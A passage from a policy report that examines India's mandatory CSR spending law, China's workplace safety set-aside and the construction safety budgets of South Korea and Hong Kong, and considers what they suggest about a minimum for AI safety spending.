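A review published by IIM Calcutta, an Indian business school, reports that some small companies not covered by the law cut their CSR because the law did not require it. This may be an example of a pure signal effect, but the report is second-hand and gives no firm basis for judging how common such cuts were.

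### What investors expected it to cost

Share prices are further evidence of how seriously investors took the figure. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, compared share price movements around news of the law at companies on either side of the size tests. They estimated that the law lowered share prices by an average of 4.1% at companies forced to spend. Dharmapala and Khanna estimated a fall of 2.6% to 3.3% around 6 August 2010, when the press reported that spending 2% would be compulsory, but their estimates fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

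If a company must give up 2% of its profit every year and gains nothing in return, its value should fall by about 2%. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute about another percentage point to costs such as running a committee and finding projects, though they call this a rough exercise. The rest of the 4.1% fall could reflect fear of more regulation or noise in share prices.

Investors seem to have thought that a softer rule would cost less. Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that affected companies regained 1.2% when news of the comply-or-explain rule emerged in December 2010, though the change is too small to distinguish from chance. *Beyond disclosure*, a study of how the law affected companies' social and environmental ratings, cites work by Panwar and colleagues that also found a positive reaction to the softening.

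Studies of the law's later effect on company value conflict. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* finds a loss even after allowing for earlier voluntary CSR, while *Does mandatory expenditure on CSR affect firm value?* finds a gain over 2012 to 2017. Companies could choose whether to comply in those years, and those that did may have been the ones with the most to gain. The second study tries to correct for this by matching similar companies. The reaction to the first news of the law avoids this problem, because no company had yet chosen whether to comply.

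### A stated figure and an enforced one

The first regime shows that a stated figure can raise spending even with little sanction behind it. In the sample used by *Beyond disclosure*, almost 95% of companies had been spending less than 2%. After the law, 87% of these spent more, and 29% reached 2%. One would expect this pattern if a published target encouraged companies to move towards 2% but each extra rupee still cost them money.

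India introduced the 2% figure together with a duty to disclose, so the Indian data cannot be used to isolate the effect of the figure. Companies may also have feared that Parliament would return to its plan to make the spending compulsory, as it eventually did. Laboratory experiments can test a figure without a disclosure duty or the threat of compulsion.

If the missing sanction had been holding companies back, spending should have jumped in 2021. The ministry's totals, from figures given to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, for the first two years and from Construction World's *Companies Report Rs 1,441,590.5 Mn CSR Spend Over Five Years* for the rest, show no obvious jump:

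| Year to March | Total CSR spending, billion rupees |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 171.0 |
| 2019 | 202.2 |
| 2020 | 249.7 |
| 2021 | 262.1 |
| 2022 | 271.4 |
| 2023 | 309.3 |
| 2024 | 349.1 |

Spending grew by 46% in the last two years before the pandemic, when a company that spent less than 2% still only had to explain why. It grew by less than 4% in the first full year of the new rules and by 33% over their first three years. These totals depend on profits and the number of companies covered as well as the law, and the pandemic disrupted all of them.

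Listed companies spent 111 rupees for every 100 required in the year to March 2020 but only 99 in the year to March 2023, according to Business Standard. The fall is surprising because penalties introduced between those years should have raised spending among companies below 2%. Companies may have come to treat 2% as an amount owed and stopped giving more. But they had also paid unusually large sums into official funds during the first year of the pandemic, and some may have been using up credit for earlier spending. To test the explanation, researchers would need to track each company's spending, required amount and credits from before the penalties to after.

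Two years after the change, many companies still spent less than the required amount. In the year to March 2023, 13,571 companies spent more than required, 1,622 spent exactly the required amount and 4,855 spent less, according to The CSR Journal, which used data from the government's CSR portal. The last group is about a quarter of the total, though companies in it with credits or continuing projects may have broken no rule. The companies that spent more were not necessarily generous, since some may have exceeded the requirement by as little as one rupee.

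Enforcement began slowly. Mondaq's *CSR Penalties Without Fault* reports that the ministry issued orders against more than thirty companies in 2023 and 2024, some of them for faulty reporting. Most companies must have faced little chance of a penalty, so comparing spending before and after 2021 can only test the effect of light enforcement. The stronger result comes from the earlier period, when most low spenders moved towards 2% even though they could lawfully ignore it.

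### Where the money went

Total spending was about US$4 billion in the year to March 2024, the latest in the official figures. A private report cited by News Arena India puts the following year's spending by 29,546 companies at 408 billion rupees, up 17%. Relatively few companies provide most of the money. *CSRs Next act* (2025), by the Indian consultancy Sattva, attributes 87% of the spending in the year to March 2024 to 4,149 companies.

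Education received about a third of the total in the year to March 2023 and health care almost a quarter, according to ministry figures in TaxGuru (2024). Companies also choose where to spend, and they tend to spend near where they are based. The ratings agency CRISIL found that only 12% of listed companies' spending in the year to March 2024 reached the districts the government identifies as furthest behind, according to Moneylife's *Corporate CSR Spending Spikes 30% in FY23-24*. Much of the rest went to industrial states where companies have their headquarters.

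Many companies also keep control of the money. More than 60% of companies with CSR budgets above 100 million rupees run projects through their own foundations, according to IndiaSpend's *How India's Rs 34,000 Crore CSR Spending Is Distributed*. Sattva finds that about half of spending in the 19 largest industries went to causes close to the industry's own needs. This spending can do good, for instance by training workers a company may later hire, but the company might have paid for some of that training anyway. Critics quoted in Devex's *Has India's multibillion-dollar CSR law delivered for development?* say the law has worked like a tax, moving money to government projects of doubtful use and away from small local charities.

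Still, evidence suggests that much of the spending was additional. *Regulation-Induced CSR* (2021) estimates that each million rupees of education spending led to 49 more enrolled pupils, two more teachers and a tenth of a new school. Relabelling old donations would not have produced these changes. The estimate may be too high, though, if companies chose places where schools were already expanding, and some of the pupils may have moved from other schools.

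*Beyond disclosure* finds that Indian companies' social and environmental ratings improved relative to those of similar companies abroad, including on measures of results. Among companies that had spent less than 2%, the gains were mostly among those that raised their spending, and they were much smaller where the money went to political causes or family trusts. Ratings improved strongly only where the CSR committee was independent and had expertise, and 43% of companies met none of the study's three criteria for such a committee. Companies chose their own committees and projects, so the better results may partly reflect which companies took the law seriously.

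## China's compulsory set-aside for workplace safety

China requires firms in twelve hazardous industries to set aside money for safety every month. This is the existing spending floor closest to one for AI safety, because it makes firms with dangerous operations pay to prevent their own accidents. Unlike the floors in Quebec and India, it lets firms keep the money they don't spend, which stays earmarked for safety, and it regulates how much they set aside much more strictly than how much they spend.

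### From coal mines to twelve industries

China's 2002 Work Safety Law made owners and managers responsible for funding safety but did not say how much they had to spend. Ma, Xu and Ma (2023), in *Research on the set-aside, use and administration for work safety expenses*, trace how the government then set the amounts, one industry at a time. In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for firms in dangerous industries to put money into a special account and use it only for safety. Rules for coal mines followed in May 2004 and for fireworks makers in March 2006. In December 2006 a single set of interim rules covered mining, construction, dangerous goods and road transport.

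In 2010 the State Council asked officials to study higher minimums. In 2012 the Ministry of Finance and the State Administration of Work Safety issued the *Administrative Measures for the Withdrawal and Use of Expenses for Safety Production*, which covered nine industries. The legislature wrote the set-aside duty into the Work Safety Law in 2014. The finance and emergency management ministries issued the current version, *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* ("Measures for the Set-aside and Use of Enterprise Work Safety Expenses"), in 2022. It added electricity and civil explosives, gave oil and gas their own rules, and raised many rates.

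### How much a firm sets aside

Mines and oil producers set aside a fixed sum per tonne. Builders set aside a share of the project's cost, and most other firms a share of the previous year's revenue. The changes between 2012 and 2022 were uneven:

| Activity | Base | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines prone to sudden bursts of gas and coal | Tonne of coal | 30 yuan | 50 yuan |
| Other coal mines with high gas levels | Tonne of coal | 30 yuan | 30 yuan |
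| Ordinary underground coal mines | Tonne of coal | 15 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Open-pit coal mines | Tonne of coal | 5 yuan | 5 yuan |
| Underground metal mines | Tonne of ore | 10 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Oil production | Tonne of crude | 17 yuan | 20 yuan |
| House building | Project cost | 2% | 3% |
| Road building | Project cost | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary freight | Last year's revenue | 1% | 1% |
| Hazardous chemicals | Last year's revenue | 4%, falling to 0.2% | 4.5%, falling to 0.2% |
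| Electricity grids | Last year's revenue | None | 0.5%, falling to 0.2% |

A charge per tonne protects safety funding when coal prices fall, because a mine owes the same amount unless it digs less. But the charge does not rise with the cost of equipment, so the 15 yuan per tonne that an ordinary underground mine sets aside buys less than it did in 2012.

For chemicals, the rate falls as revenue rises. A chemical firm with revenue of 1.2 billion yuan last year owes the following amounts this year:

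| Part of revenue | Rate | Amount due (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 million | 4.5% | 450,000 |
| Next 90 million | 2.25% | 2,025,000 |
| Next 900 million | 0.55% | 4,950,000 |
| Last 200 million | 0.2% | 400,000 |
| Total: 1.2 billion | 0.65% on average | 7,825,000 |

The firm sets aside a twelfth of this, about 652,000 yuan, each month. The 2012 rates would have required 7.1 million yuan a year, so the revision raised this firm's obligation by about 10%. Ma and colleagues use the same example but get 3.37 million yuan a year because they misplaced a decimal point in the third row.

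Each rate applies only to its own part of revenue, so a firm gains nothing by staying just below a limit, whereas an Australian employer could under the Training Guarantee. The scale favours large firms, since a chemical company with revenue of 10 million yuan sets aside 4.5% of it and one with 10 billion sets aside about 0.25%. Large plants may well need less safety equipment for each yuan of sales, but the low rate means the minimum is least likely to increase spending at the firms that could cause the largest accidents.

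### What the money can pay for

Firms may use the money for protective equipment, escape and rescue gear, monitoring systems, safety training, emergency drills, inspections, safety liability insurance and rewards for workers who report hazards. Each industry also has its own list of permitted uses, which for coal mines includes draining gas from the seam. Every list ends with "other" spending directly related to safety.

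Firms cannot use the money for wages or benefits, or for the safety equipment that a new plant must have when it opens. Excluding wages prevents an easy form of relabelling, in which a company counts part of its managers' pay as safety spending. It also means that a firm cannot count the salary of a newly hired safety engineer. A minimum for safety research could hardly exclude wages, because researchers' pay is a large part of the cost.

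Some eligible spending also serves other purposes. Coal mines can count mechanisation, automation and robots, which take miners out of danger but also save on labour. A mine that had already planned to buy the machines could pay for them with its safety money without breaking any rule.

Firms must spend the set-aside first on meeting legal safety standards and fixing hazards that inspectors have told them to fix, so much of the money may pay for things they already had to do. If a mine needs 10 million yuan a year to comply with other safety laws and must set aside 8 million, the set-aside requires no extra spending. It could still help if the mine would otherwise have ignored those laws, which may be common where enforcement is weak.

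### Unspent money and overspending

The firm records the set-aside as a cost each month. The State Council's 2004 decision called for the money to be kept in a special account, but the current measures require only separate bookkeeping, so a company could report a large safety balance while holding little cash. No official or outside body may collect the money or hold it for the firm, although a parent company may pool part of its subsidiaries' funds.

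What happens next depends on how much the firm spends:

| Situation | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|
| It spends less than it set aside | The balance carries over to the next year |
| It spends less than 60% of the year's required amount | It must also disclose this and send regulators a written explanation, reviewed by its board or shareholders, by the end of April |
| Its balance reaches three times the previous year's required amount | It stops setting money aside until the balance falls below that level |
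| It spends more than the year's set-aside and its earlier balance | It records the difference as an extra set-aside at the end of the year |
| It has to do this two years in a row | It may raise its own rate by the latest shortfall |

Builders are an exception to the first rule, because they must return leftover safety money to the client when the project ends. When other firms close or change their business, they can usually take any unspent safety money as profit, but mines and producers of dangerous goods must first use it to deal with the hazards they leave behind.

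The limit on balances changed repeatedly. Under the 2012 measures, a large firm could ask to set aside less once its balance reached 1.5% of annual revenue. The ministries' consultation draft of June 2022 would have let firms do so once the balance covered one year's planned amount. The final version requires three years' worth. For the chemical firm above, assuming steady revenue, the limit would be 18 million yuan under the 2012 rule (if it counted as a large firm), 7.8 million under the draft and 23.5 million under the final version.

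### Setting aside and spending

A duty to set money aside is weaker than a duty to spend it. Suppose the chemical firm's revenue stays the same and it spends nothing on safety. After three years its balance reaches the limit and it can stop setting money aside. It has to explain itself every year, and officials could punish it, since the *Work Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires firms to use the money as well as set it aside. But neither the law nor the measures set a minimum for spending.

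If the firm instead spends exactly 60% of the required amount, or about 4.7 million yuan a year, it does not have to provide an explanation. Its balance grows by about 3.1 million yuan a year and reaches the limit after seven and a half years. From then on, it sets aside only as much as it spends. The firm can therefore spend 0.39% of revenue indefinitely, although the official rate is 0.65%.

The set-aside also changes who inside the firm has a reason to spend. Under a pay-or-spend levy, a firm that spends *s* when the floor is *r* pays out the larger of the two. Under the set-aside, the firm's *recorded* cost is still the larger of the two, but only *s* leaves the firm as cash. A manager whose bonus depends on reported profit can therefore buy safety equipment from the set-aside balance without reducing the bonus, while an owner who cares about cash bears the full price. The threshold effect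 should then be stronger at listed and state-owned companies, where managers answer for reported results, than at a small private mine run by its owner.

Safety spending is often uneven, and a reserve accommodates this better than an annual spending duty. A mine that needs a 20 million yuan ventilation system can save for it over several years instead of wasting money each December to reach a target. India had to add a special account for continuing projects to achieve something similar. But under a rule like China's, an AI developer could comply for years by building up a research reserve it barely used.

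Corporate groups can also make their figures look better by pooling safety money in the parent company. A subsidiary records its transfer to the parent as spending, so it can pass the 60% mark before any of the money has been used. The parent must still use the money for safety.

### Under-provision, misuse and profits

The evidence on what firms do with the money comes mostly from official descriptions. In explaining their 2022 draft, the ministries said the 2012 measures had raised firms' safety spending but gave no figures. They also admitted that builders still won contracts with low bids and cut safety money indirectly, even though the 2012 measures barred them from cutting it when bidding.

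Ma and colleagues describe similar problems in other industries. Some owners, especially of small and medium-sized firms, see the money as a cost with no return and try to keep it down. Safety and finance departments communicate too little, and some firms compile statistics instead of keeping proper accounts. Ma and colleagues also think the penalties are too low. Their account is plausible, but they do not say how many firms behave this way.

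An inspection form for construction companies, issued with a 2023 copy of the measures, has separate columns for the amount due, the amount set aside, the amount used properly and the amount misused. Completed forms would show whether firms mainly fail to set the money aside or misuse it afterwards. The rules on large balances, which include a limit of three years' money, suggest that some firms are also slow to spend it.

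The account also lets firms smooth their profits to some extent. Because the charge is based on last year's revenue or this year's output, a big safety purchase from the balance doesn't reduce profit in the year the firm makes it. That is harmless and arguably the point of a reserve. The 2012 measures also let firms raise their own rates "appropriately" according to their safety needs. A firm could have set aside more in a good year and bought equipment from the balance in a bad one, making its profits look steadier than they were, though the rules don't show how often firms did this. Since 2022, a firm may raise its rate only after overspending for two years in a row, and only by the latest shortfall, which makes smoothing much harder.

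### Did the set-aside reduce accidents?

Deaths in China's coal mines fell from about 6,000 in 2004, when the set-aside began, to a few hundred a year by the end of the 2010s, according to official figures. The set-aside may have contributed, but the government also took many other steps to make mines safer in those years.

China closed thousands of small mines, which generally had the worst safety records. Closures alone can greatly lower the national death rate. Suppose small mines produce 100 million tonnes of coal a year with 6 deaths per million tonnes, and large mines produce 200 million tonnes with 1 death per million. Together they have 800 deaths a year. If the small mines close and the large ones replace their output at 1 death per million tonnes, deaths fall to 300, although no mine has become safer.

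Inspection also increased. Biddulph (2019), in *The Impact of Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms on Bureaucratic Inertia*, reports that China had 43,735 full-time work safety inspectors in June 2008, almost twice as many as in 2003. The first set-aside rules came in the middle of this expansion. Enforcement was not necessarily strict, because local agencies were still short of staff and under pressure to protect economic growth. The government often responded to accidents with campaigns of intense inspection and severe punishment, which could reduce accidents for a while regardless of how much firms had set aside.

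The effects of the later rate changes are no easier to isolate, because other safety reforms took place around the same time. The State Council Work Safety Committee's national plan (2022) lists several from the preceding five years, including a new emergency management ministry, a system for holding local leaders responsible for safety, and campaigns in mining and chemicals. In March 2022, eight months before the new rates took effect, the ministry issued a separate safety plan for hazardous chemicals, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to strengthen safe production of hazardous chemicals* (2022).

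A comparison within industries would be more informative than the national trend. In 2022 the set-aside rate rose by two thirds for coal mines prone to gas bursts but stayed the same for other high-gas mines. It rose by half for underground metal mines but stayed the same for open-pit ones. If the set-aside prevents accidents, the mines whose rates rose should have improved more than the others, after allowing for earlier trends. The comparison could still be biased, because the ministries raised rates where they thought the dangers were growing, and inspectors probably concentrated on the same mines. But closures and national campaigns would be less likely to produce a false result than they are in the national trend, provided researchers followed the same mines over time.

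### The 2026 draft

In June 2026 the emergency management ministry proposed new guidance on safety spending and invited comments until 5 July. Lexis China's *MEM Proposes Measures to Strengthen Management of Work Safety Expenditures by Enterprises* (2026) reports that the draft calls for strict application of the set-aside rates, proper priorities in using the money and a better "negative list", presumably of costs that firms may not pay from the set-aside. The draft also proposes more data analysis, closer cooperation between government departments and policy training.

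These proposals concern compliance with the existing rates. The ministry would have little reason to make them if it believed firms were setting aside the full amount and using it properly, so the draft suggests that the problems of 2022 persist. The draft is weaker evidence of how serious those problems are, because Chinese official documents often call for stricter implementation of rules that most firms already follow.

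The 2022 revision ended the requirement that firms file their spending plans and results with regulators each year. A national online system, which the ministry's research centre later helped build, partly reverses that change by collecting figures on how much firms set aside and use. Researchers could use these records to see how many firms spend just over 60% of the required amount or let their balances build up to the limit. Bunching at either point would show that firms were responding to the rules rather than to their safety needs.

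### State ownership, inspection and the signal effect

Parts of the set-aside could work as a signal. A government that fixes a rate for each industry tells managers which activities it considers most dangerous and roughly what it expects them to spend. Some evidence suggests that firms adopt the official rates. One listed company that makes lithium salts and explosives copied the legal rates for chemicals and mining exactly into its 2023 internal rules. A planning template on the website of the construction bureau in Linyi, a city in eastern China, is pre-filled with the 3% minimum as the rate of whichever company fills it in.

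But this is not evidence of levelling down. The 2022 measures let a company raise its rate only after two years of overspending, so most companies should be using the official rate. Using that rate also doesn't limit what a company spends, and the rules for companies that overspend two years in a row suggest the ministries expected some to exceed the minimum regularly.

The ministries also based some of the rates on what firms were already doing. For metal and other non-coal mines, they studied more than 80 companies in ten provinces. For electricity grids, they used the revenue and safety spending of 27 provincial companies belonging to State Grid, the largest state-owned operator, so these companies were spending on safety before the set-aside covered them. The final grid rates were 0.1 percentage points lower than those in the draft. A floor set this way will mainly bind firms that spend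 less than is usual in their industry, and other firms will learn little from it.

State-owned companies hear about safety from many other sources. In 2016 the Communist Party leadership and State Council declared it a "red line" that safety must never be sacrificed for economic growth. Under the 2026 draft, companies owned by the central government should set an example in managing safety money. According to *The initiation of the central safety production assessment inspection* (GMT8 Press, 2026), central inspection teams were due to visit all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China from June 2026. A manager whose career depends on the Party may raise safety spending after such a visit without thinking about the set-aside rate.

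The electricity grids are a better place to look for a signal effect because they had the same owner and much the same political pressure before and after November 2022, when they first received an official rate. Researchers could check whether grids already spending above the new rate then cut their spending towards it. If they did not, the rate probably added little to what their owner was already telling them. Private firms in civil explosives, the other newly covered industry, would make a useful comparison because they face the same kind of rule but do not have the same owner.

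## Safety budgets in construction contracts in South Korea and Hong Kong

Builders often win contracts by offering the lowest price, and safety is one of the easiest costs to leave out of a bid. Suppose two builders would each spend HK$98 million on everything except safety. If one plans to spend another HK$2 million on safety and the other only HK$500,000, the second can bid HK$1.5 million less. The client may never notice the missing safety work, and injured workers bear much of the cost of an accident. Careful builders then have to cut safety spending too or lose work.

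South Korea and Hong Kong try to take safety out of this competition by making the client pay for it separately. A Korean client adds a fixed percentage to the contract, which the builder may use only for safety. A Hong Kong government client pays for listed safety tasks once it has checked that the builder has done them. Both schemes protect only spending on listed items, so a bidder can still save money with a tighter schedule or cheaper subcontractors, either of which may make the site more dangerous.

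### South Korea's safety budget

The Korean scheme dates from 1988. The client works out the *occupational safety and health management cost* as a share of what the project will spend on materials and direct labour. If the contract does not separate these items, the rules assume that they make up 70% of the price. The labour ministry raised the rates for contracts signed from January 2025:

| Type of work | Under 500 million won | 500 million to 5 billion won | 5 billion won or more | Same size, before 2025 |
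|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 3.11% | 2.28% + 4.325 million won | 2.37% | 1.97% |
| Civil engineering, such as roads | 3.15% | 2.53% + 3.3 million won | 2.60% | 1.97% |
| Heavy construction, such as dams and tunnels | 3.64% | 3.05% + 2.975 million won | 3.11% | 2.44% |
| Special works | 2.07% | 1.59% + 2.45 million won | 1.64% | 1.27% |

A building with 10 billion won of materials and direct labour now has a safety budget of 237 million won, up from 197 million. The rate rose by 20% for large buildings and by 32% for large road projects. If materials and direct labour make up 70% of the contract price, a safety budget of 2.37% of those costs is about 1.7% of the price.

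Builders can spend the money on safety managers' wages, guardrails and other safety installations, protective equipment, training and health checks. The ministry has had trouble defining the limits. It used to list every permitted item. *The current status and problem analysis of the occupational safety and health expenses in construction* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2010) reports that builders sent the ministry many queries because they feared inspectors would object to unlisted items, even those that plainly served safety. In 2012 the ministry defined eight categories of spending and listed only what builders could not buy, according to the trade magazine *설비건설* (2012). A 2022 revision let them buy "smart" safety equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Expansion of Construction Safety and Health Management Expense Usage*.

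Other rules guard against relabelling ordinary costs as safety spending. The rules from before July 2002, as printed in the magazine *안전기술* (2002), barred builders from spending the safety budget on anything already itemised in the project's design. A head office could draw on the budget only if it had a safety department with at least three full-time staff, and then for no more than 500 million won a year.

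The same text required builders to spend at least the budgeted amount, but the 2002 amendment appears to have deleted that article. Today the client can deduct or reclaim any money the builder leaves unspent or misuses. Builders must also spend in step with the work, using at least half the budget by the time the project is half finished and at least 90% when it is 90% finished, so they cannot build up a reserve the way firms can under China's set-aside rules.

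If a builder must return unspent safety money, extra safety spending costs it nothing up to the budgeted amount, as under a pay-or-spend levy. But if it relabels 1 million won of ordinary site costs as safety spending, it keeps 1 million won that it would otherwise have had to return.

The fine for misusing the safety budget is at most 10 million won (about US$7,000). On a building with 50 billion won of materials and direct labour, the safety budget is about 1.2 billion won, so the maximum fine is less than 1% of it. Having to repay the money is a bigger threat, but only if someone notices the misuse. The client or its supervising engineer must check the spending records at least every six months. A receipt shows that the builder bought a guardrail, but the checker has to visit the site to see whether anyone installed it.

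### Korean spending and accidents

A safety budget based on construction cost does not depend on how long the work lasts. Kwon, in *Operational Status of OSH Management Costs*, calculated average monthly safety spending at 144 sites of the Korea Land and Housing Corporation, the public developer he works for. Under the old rates, civil engineering sites consistently spent less per month than building sites, because they tended to be cheaper but take longer. They therefore had more difficulty covering safety managers' wages, repairs and regular training.

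Suppose a road project has 10 billion won of materials and direct labour and takes 40 months. The old rate gave it about 4.9 million won a month for safety. If a safety manager costs 5 million won a month, that would not cover even one. The new rate provides 6.5 million won, which leaves 1.5 million for everything else. Kwon found that the new rates would help civil engineering most but still leave some long projects without enough money, and he recommends adjusting the budget for a project's length. His figures do not show whether sites with less safety money per month had more accidents.

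The largest builders' reports give no sign that safety improves in proportion to spending. iNews24 (2026) compared the ten largest builders' figures for 2024 and 2025. For three of them it gives both total safety spending and an accident rate for subcontractors' workers:

| Builder | Safety spending, billion won | Accident rate at subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai E&C | 277.3 → 298.5 | 2.78 → 3.78 |
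| DL E&C | 102.0 → 95.8 | 1.30 → 1.64 |
| IPARK Hyundai Development | 67.5 → 50.5 | 0.86% → 0.42% |

The first two rates count lost-time injuries per hour worked, and the third is a percentage of workers, so the rates can be compared only within a company. IPARK cut spending by a quarter but raised site inspections from 274 to 734, and its accident rate halved. This fits the idea that checking matters more than the amount spent, but it is one company over two years. Companies may also spend more because their sites have become more dangerous, which would hide any benefit of the money. These totals include much more than the legally required budget, so they are weak evidence of the effect of the legally required rates.

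*The Benefit Cost Analysis of the Accident Prevention Cost in Construction Work* (2005) surveyed 526 sites and derived a formula for predicting accidents and their costs from prevention spending. A tunnel needs more safety spending than a warehouse because it is more dangerous, so the formula will understate the benefit of prevention unless it fully accounts for this difference in danger.

National figures cannot yet show whether the 2025 increase worked. Construction deaths rose that year, according to Financial News (2026), and reached 286, or 47% of all deaths in the official count. The first half of 2026 had 105 deaths, 33 fewer than the same period of 2025, as Asia Business Daily reports. But many sites in 2025 were still working under contracts with the old rates, and the ministry attributes the later fall to stronger oversight and greater efforts on sites. Legal pressure on builders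 also grew in 2026, when the National Assembly approved fines of up to 5% of operating profit for companies where safety violations lead to three or more deaths in a year, according to Newspim (2026). A fine that large gives a large builder a far stronger reason to care about safety than a 10 million won penalty for misusing its safety budget.

Korean clients must also fund a second safety budget, for protecting structures and the area around a site, but it has no set percentage. Asia Today (2026) reports that the amounts varied widely between clients and that critics thought many sites received too little. In June 2026 the land ministry published a manual with standard staffing levels and prices. Some of the variation must reflect real differences between projects, but a fixed rate at least stops a client from budgeting almost nothing. The city of Ulsan has adopted fixed rates for the services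 it buys. Since May 2026 it has set aside 3.11% of the cost of materials and direct labour for safety in high-risk work such as logging, and at least 0.9% in low-risk work, according to Kukmin Ilbo (2026).

### Hong Kong's payments for completed tasks

Hong Kong's government began its Pay for Safety Scheme as a trial in 1996. Chan, Chan and Choi (2010), in *An empirical survey of the benefits of implementing Pay for Safety Scheme*, explain how it works. The client reserves about 2% of the contract sum for a list of safety tasks, so bidders do not compete on the price of those tasks. Each month the client pays for the tasks that the builder has completed satisfactorily. These include writing and updating a safety plan, providing a safety officer, holding committee meetings, joining a weekly safety walk and training workers. The payment for training depends on how many workers attend.

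On a HK$200 million contract, about HK$4 million would depend on these tasks. A builder loses the payment for any task it skips, and can lose the right to bid for government work if it keeps failing to comply. The scheme generally covers public contracts worth HK$20 million or more, and long-term maintenance contracts worth HK$50 million or more. Contracts lasting six months or less can be exempt. The Housing Authority, which builds public housing, adopted a similar scheme in 2000.

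The builder does not have to spend what it receives, so this is not a spending floor. Suppose the client pays HK$600 for each worker who attends a course. If the course costs the builder HK$400, the builder makes a profit of HK$200 and will want to train as many workers as the client will pay for. If the course costs HK$800, the builder will provide it only if it values the training at HK$200 or more. The builder therefore has a reason to find cheaper ways of doing the task, which is an advantage over a rule that rewards spending for its own sake. But it also has a reason to do as little as the client will accept, for example by keeping safety talks as short as possible.

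### Covered and uncovered sites

Public works sites have far fewer accidents than the rest of Hong Kong's construction industry. The recent figures below come from the Development Bureau and the earlier ones from several official sources:

| Reported accidents per 1,000 workers | Public works | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 62 (airport programme only) | |
| 1998 | | about 248 |
| 2004 | 19.1 | |
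| 2007 | | 60.6 |
| 2015 | 9.7 | 39.1 |
| 2018 | 11.6 | 31.7 |
| 2019 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 2025 | 4.8 | 21.3 |

The industry column includes public works, so the gap between public and private sites is larger than it looks. But the gap may predate the scheme. In 1995 the accident rate on the contracts for Hong Kong's new airport and its transport links was about a quarter of the whole industry's rate in 1998. In 2025 the rate on public works was slightly less than a quarter of the industry's. The airport builders were not typical of public works, and the programme had its own safety campaign. Still, a large government client could evidently achieve a rate far below the industry's before it began paying for safety tasks.

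Public works differ from private sites in many other ways. The government launched a programme of independent safety audits in the same year as the payments. From 2002 it set a limit on accidents in public works, which fell from 1.4 per 100,000 hours worked to 1.0 by April 2004, according to the Development Bureau. In 2008 it announced compulsory safety seminars for site supervisors and a limit on layers of subcontracting, as *Construction accident rate falls* (2008) reports. Any of these measures could have reduced accidents, as could differences in the work itself, because building a new road and renovating an old flat expose workers to different dangers.

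The trend over time does not show that the scheme reduced accidents either. Between 2015 and 2025 the accident rate fell by 51% in public works and by 46% in the industry as a whole. Most of the fall in public works came in 2019, when the scheme was more than twenty years old. The scheme's existence alone cannot explain that drop, although a change in how the government ran it might.

Chan and colleagues report that a government engineering department compared contracts covered by the scheme with uncovered ones for similar work and found that the covered ones were generally safer. This is better evidence than the comparison with private sites. But contracts outside the scheme tend to be smaller or shorter, and small builders often have weaker safety management whatever the client pays for. Comparing contracts just above and just below HK$20 million would reduce this problem, if officials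 had not split projects to keep them under the threshold.

### Amount, verification and message

The two schemes set aside similar sums, close to 2% of the contract, but they give the builder different reasons to act:

| | South Korea | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| What the client fixes | A budget for safety | A list of tasks and a sum to pay for them |
| What the builder must show | Spending on permitted items | Completion of the tasks |
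| What happens to money saved | The client can reclaim it | The builder keeps it |
| Easiest way to cheat | Bill ordinary costs as safety | Do the task badly |

The Korean design lets the builder, who may know the site best, choose the safety measures. Hong Kong's government must choose the tasks in advance, and a builder is not paid for a useful precaution that is not on the list. The choice between the two designs depends on what the client can verify. A client can easily count the workers at a safety course, but cannot easily tell whether the right share of a supervisor's salary went to safety. Much AI safety work is harder to list in advance than construction safety work. A government buying an AI system could pay for specified tests of it, but could not pay for exploratory research in the same way, because nobody can describe the completed task beforehand.

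Hong Kong's Construction Industry Council has published model contract clauses that combine payment for tasks with payment for performance. Paying for performance gives builders a reason to make safety talks useful, but also a reason not to report injuries if performance measures include accident figures.

We cannot yet tell how much the amount mattered in either place. Korea's 2025 increase is a good opportunity to find out. A building contract signed in December 2024 has a smaller safety budget than a similar one signed in January 2025, yet the two sites may operate at the same time, under the same inspectors and with the same messages from the government. If the sites with larger budgets have fewer accidents, the money is the most likely cause. Researchers would need to check that builders had not rushed to sign contracts for their most dangerous projects before the increase. Since August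 2026, large companies have also had to publish their safety spending and accidents, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026). These figures will help to describe what companies do, but each company's totals combine contracts from before and after the increase.

There is some evidence of a signal effect in Hong Kong, where Chan and colleagues surveyed 145 people with experience of the scheme who worked for clients and builders. Respondents rated more safety training as its greatest benefit, followed by greater awareness of safety, the development of safety management systems and stronger commitment. More training is unsurprising because the government pays for it directly. Awareness and commitment are closer to a change of attitude, and a weekly walk around the site with the client's staff could well remind managers that the client cares about safety. But these are the opinions of people who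 took part in the scheme, and fewer accidents was not among the four benefits they rated highest.

If the message had changed builders' attitudes deeply, they should also have become safer on private sites, where nobody paid them for the safety tasks. Accidents fell across the industry, but stricter laws or better equipment could have had the same effect. Private developers were slow to copy the scheme. A voluntary version, under which they reserve 0.5% to 2% of the contract sum, began in October 2005, after nine years of experience on public projects had persuaded the industry's main associations to promote the idea. By February 2009 only 54 sites had joined, and 21 of them were still active. Chan and colleagues say that too few private projects used the scheme and that private accident rates remained very high.

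## Experiments that separate a stated minimum from its enforcement

When South Korea raised its construction safety rates in 2025, builders got more money and a stronger signal on the same day, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In an experiment, researchers can state a minimum without enforcing it, or hold the penalty constant and change only the minimum. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, a paper on why people comply with laws, notes that one of these effects is "exceedingly difficult" to test in the field. The experiments mostly used students, and in one case parents, so the results do not transfer directly to firms. Two theories predict what a stated minimum should do.

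### What people infer from a law

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model people who decide whether to do something costly that benefits others, such as not polluting. In the simplest version, a person does it if

*ve* − *c* + *y* + Δ ≥ 0.

*v* is how much the person cares about others, *e* is the benefit to others, *c* is the cost, and *y* is the subsidy for acting or the penalty for not acting. The last term, Δ, is the gain in reputation. It is large when almost everyone acts, because those who refuse look bad, and when hardly anyone acts, because those who do look admirable. It is smallest when both choices are common.

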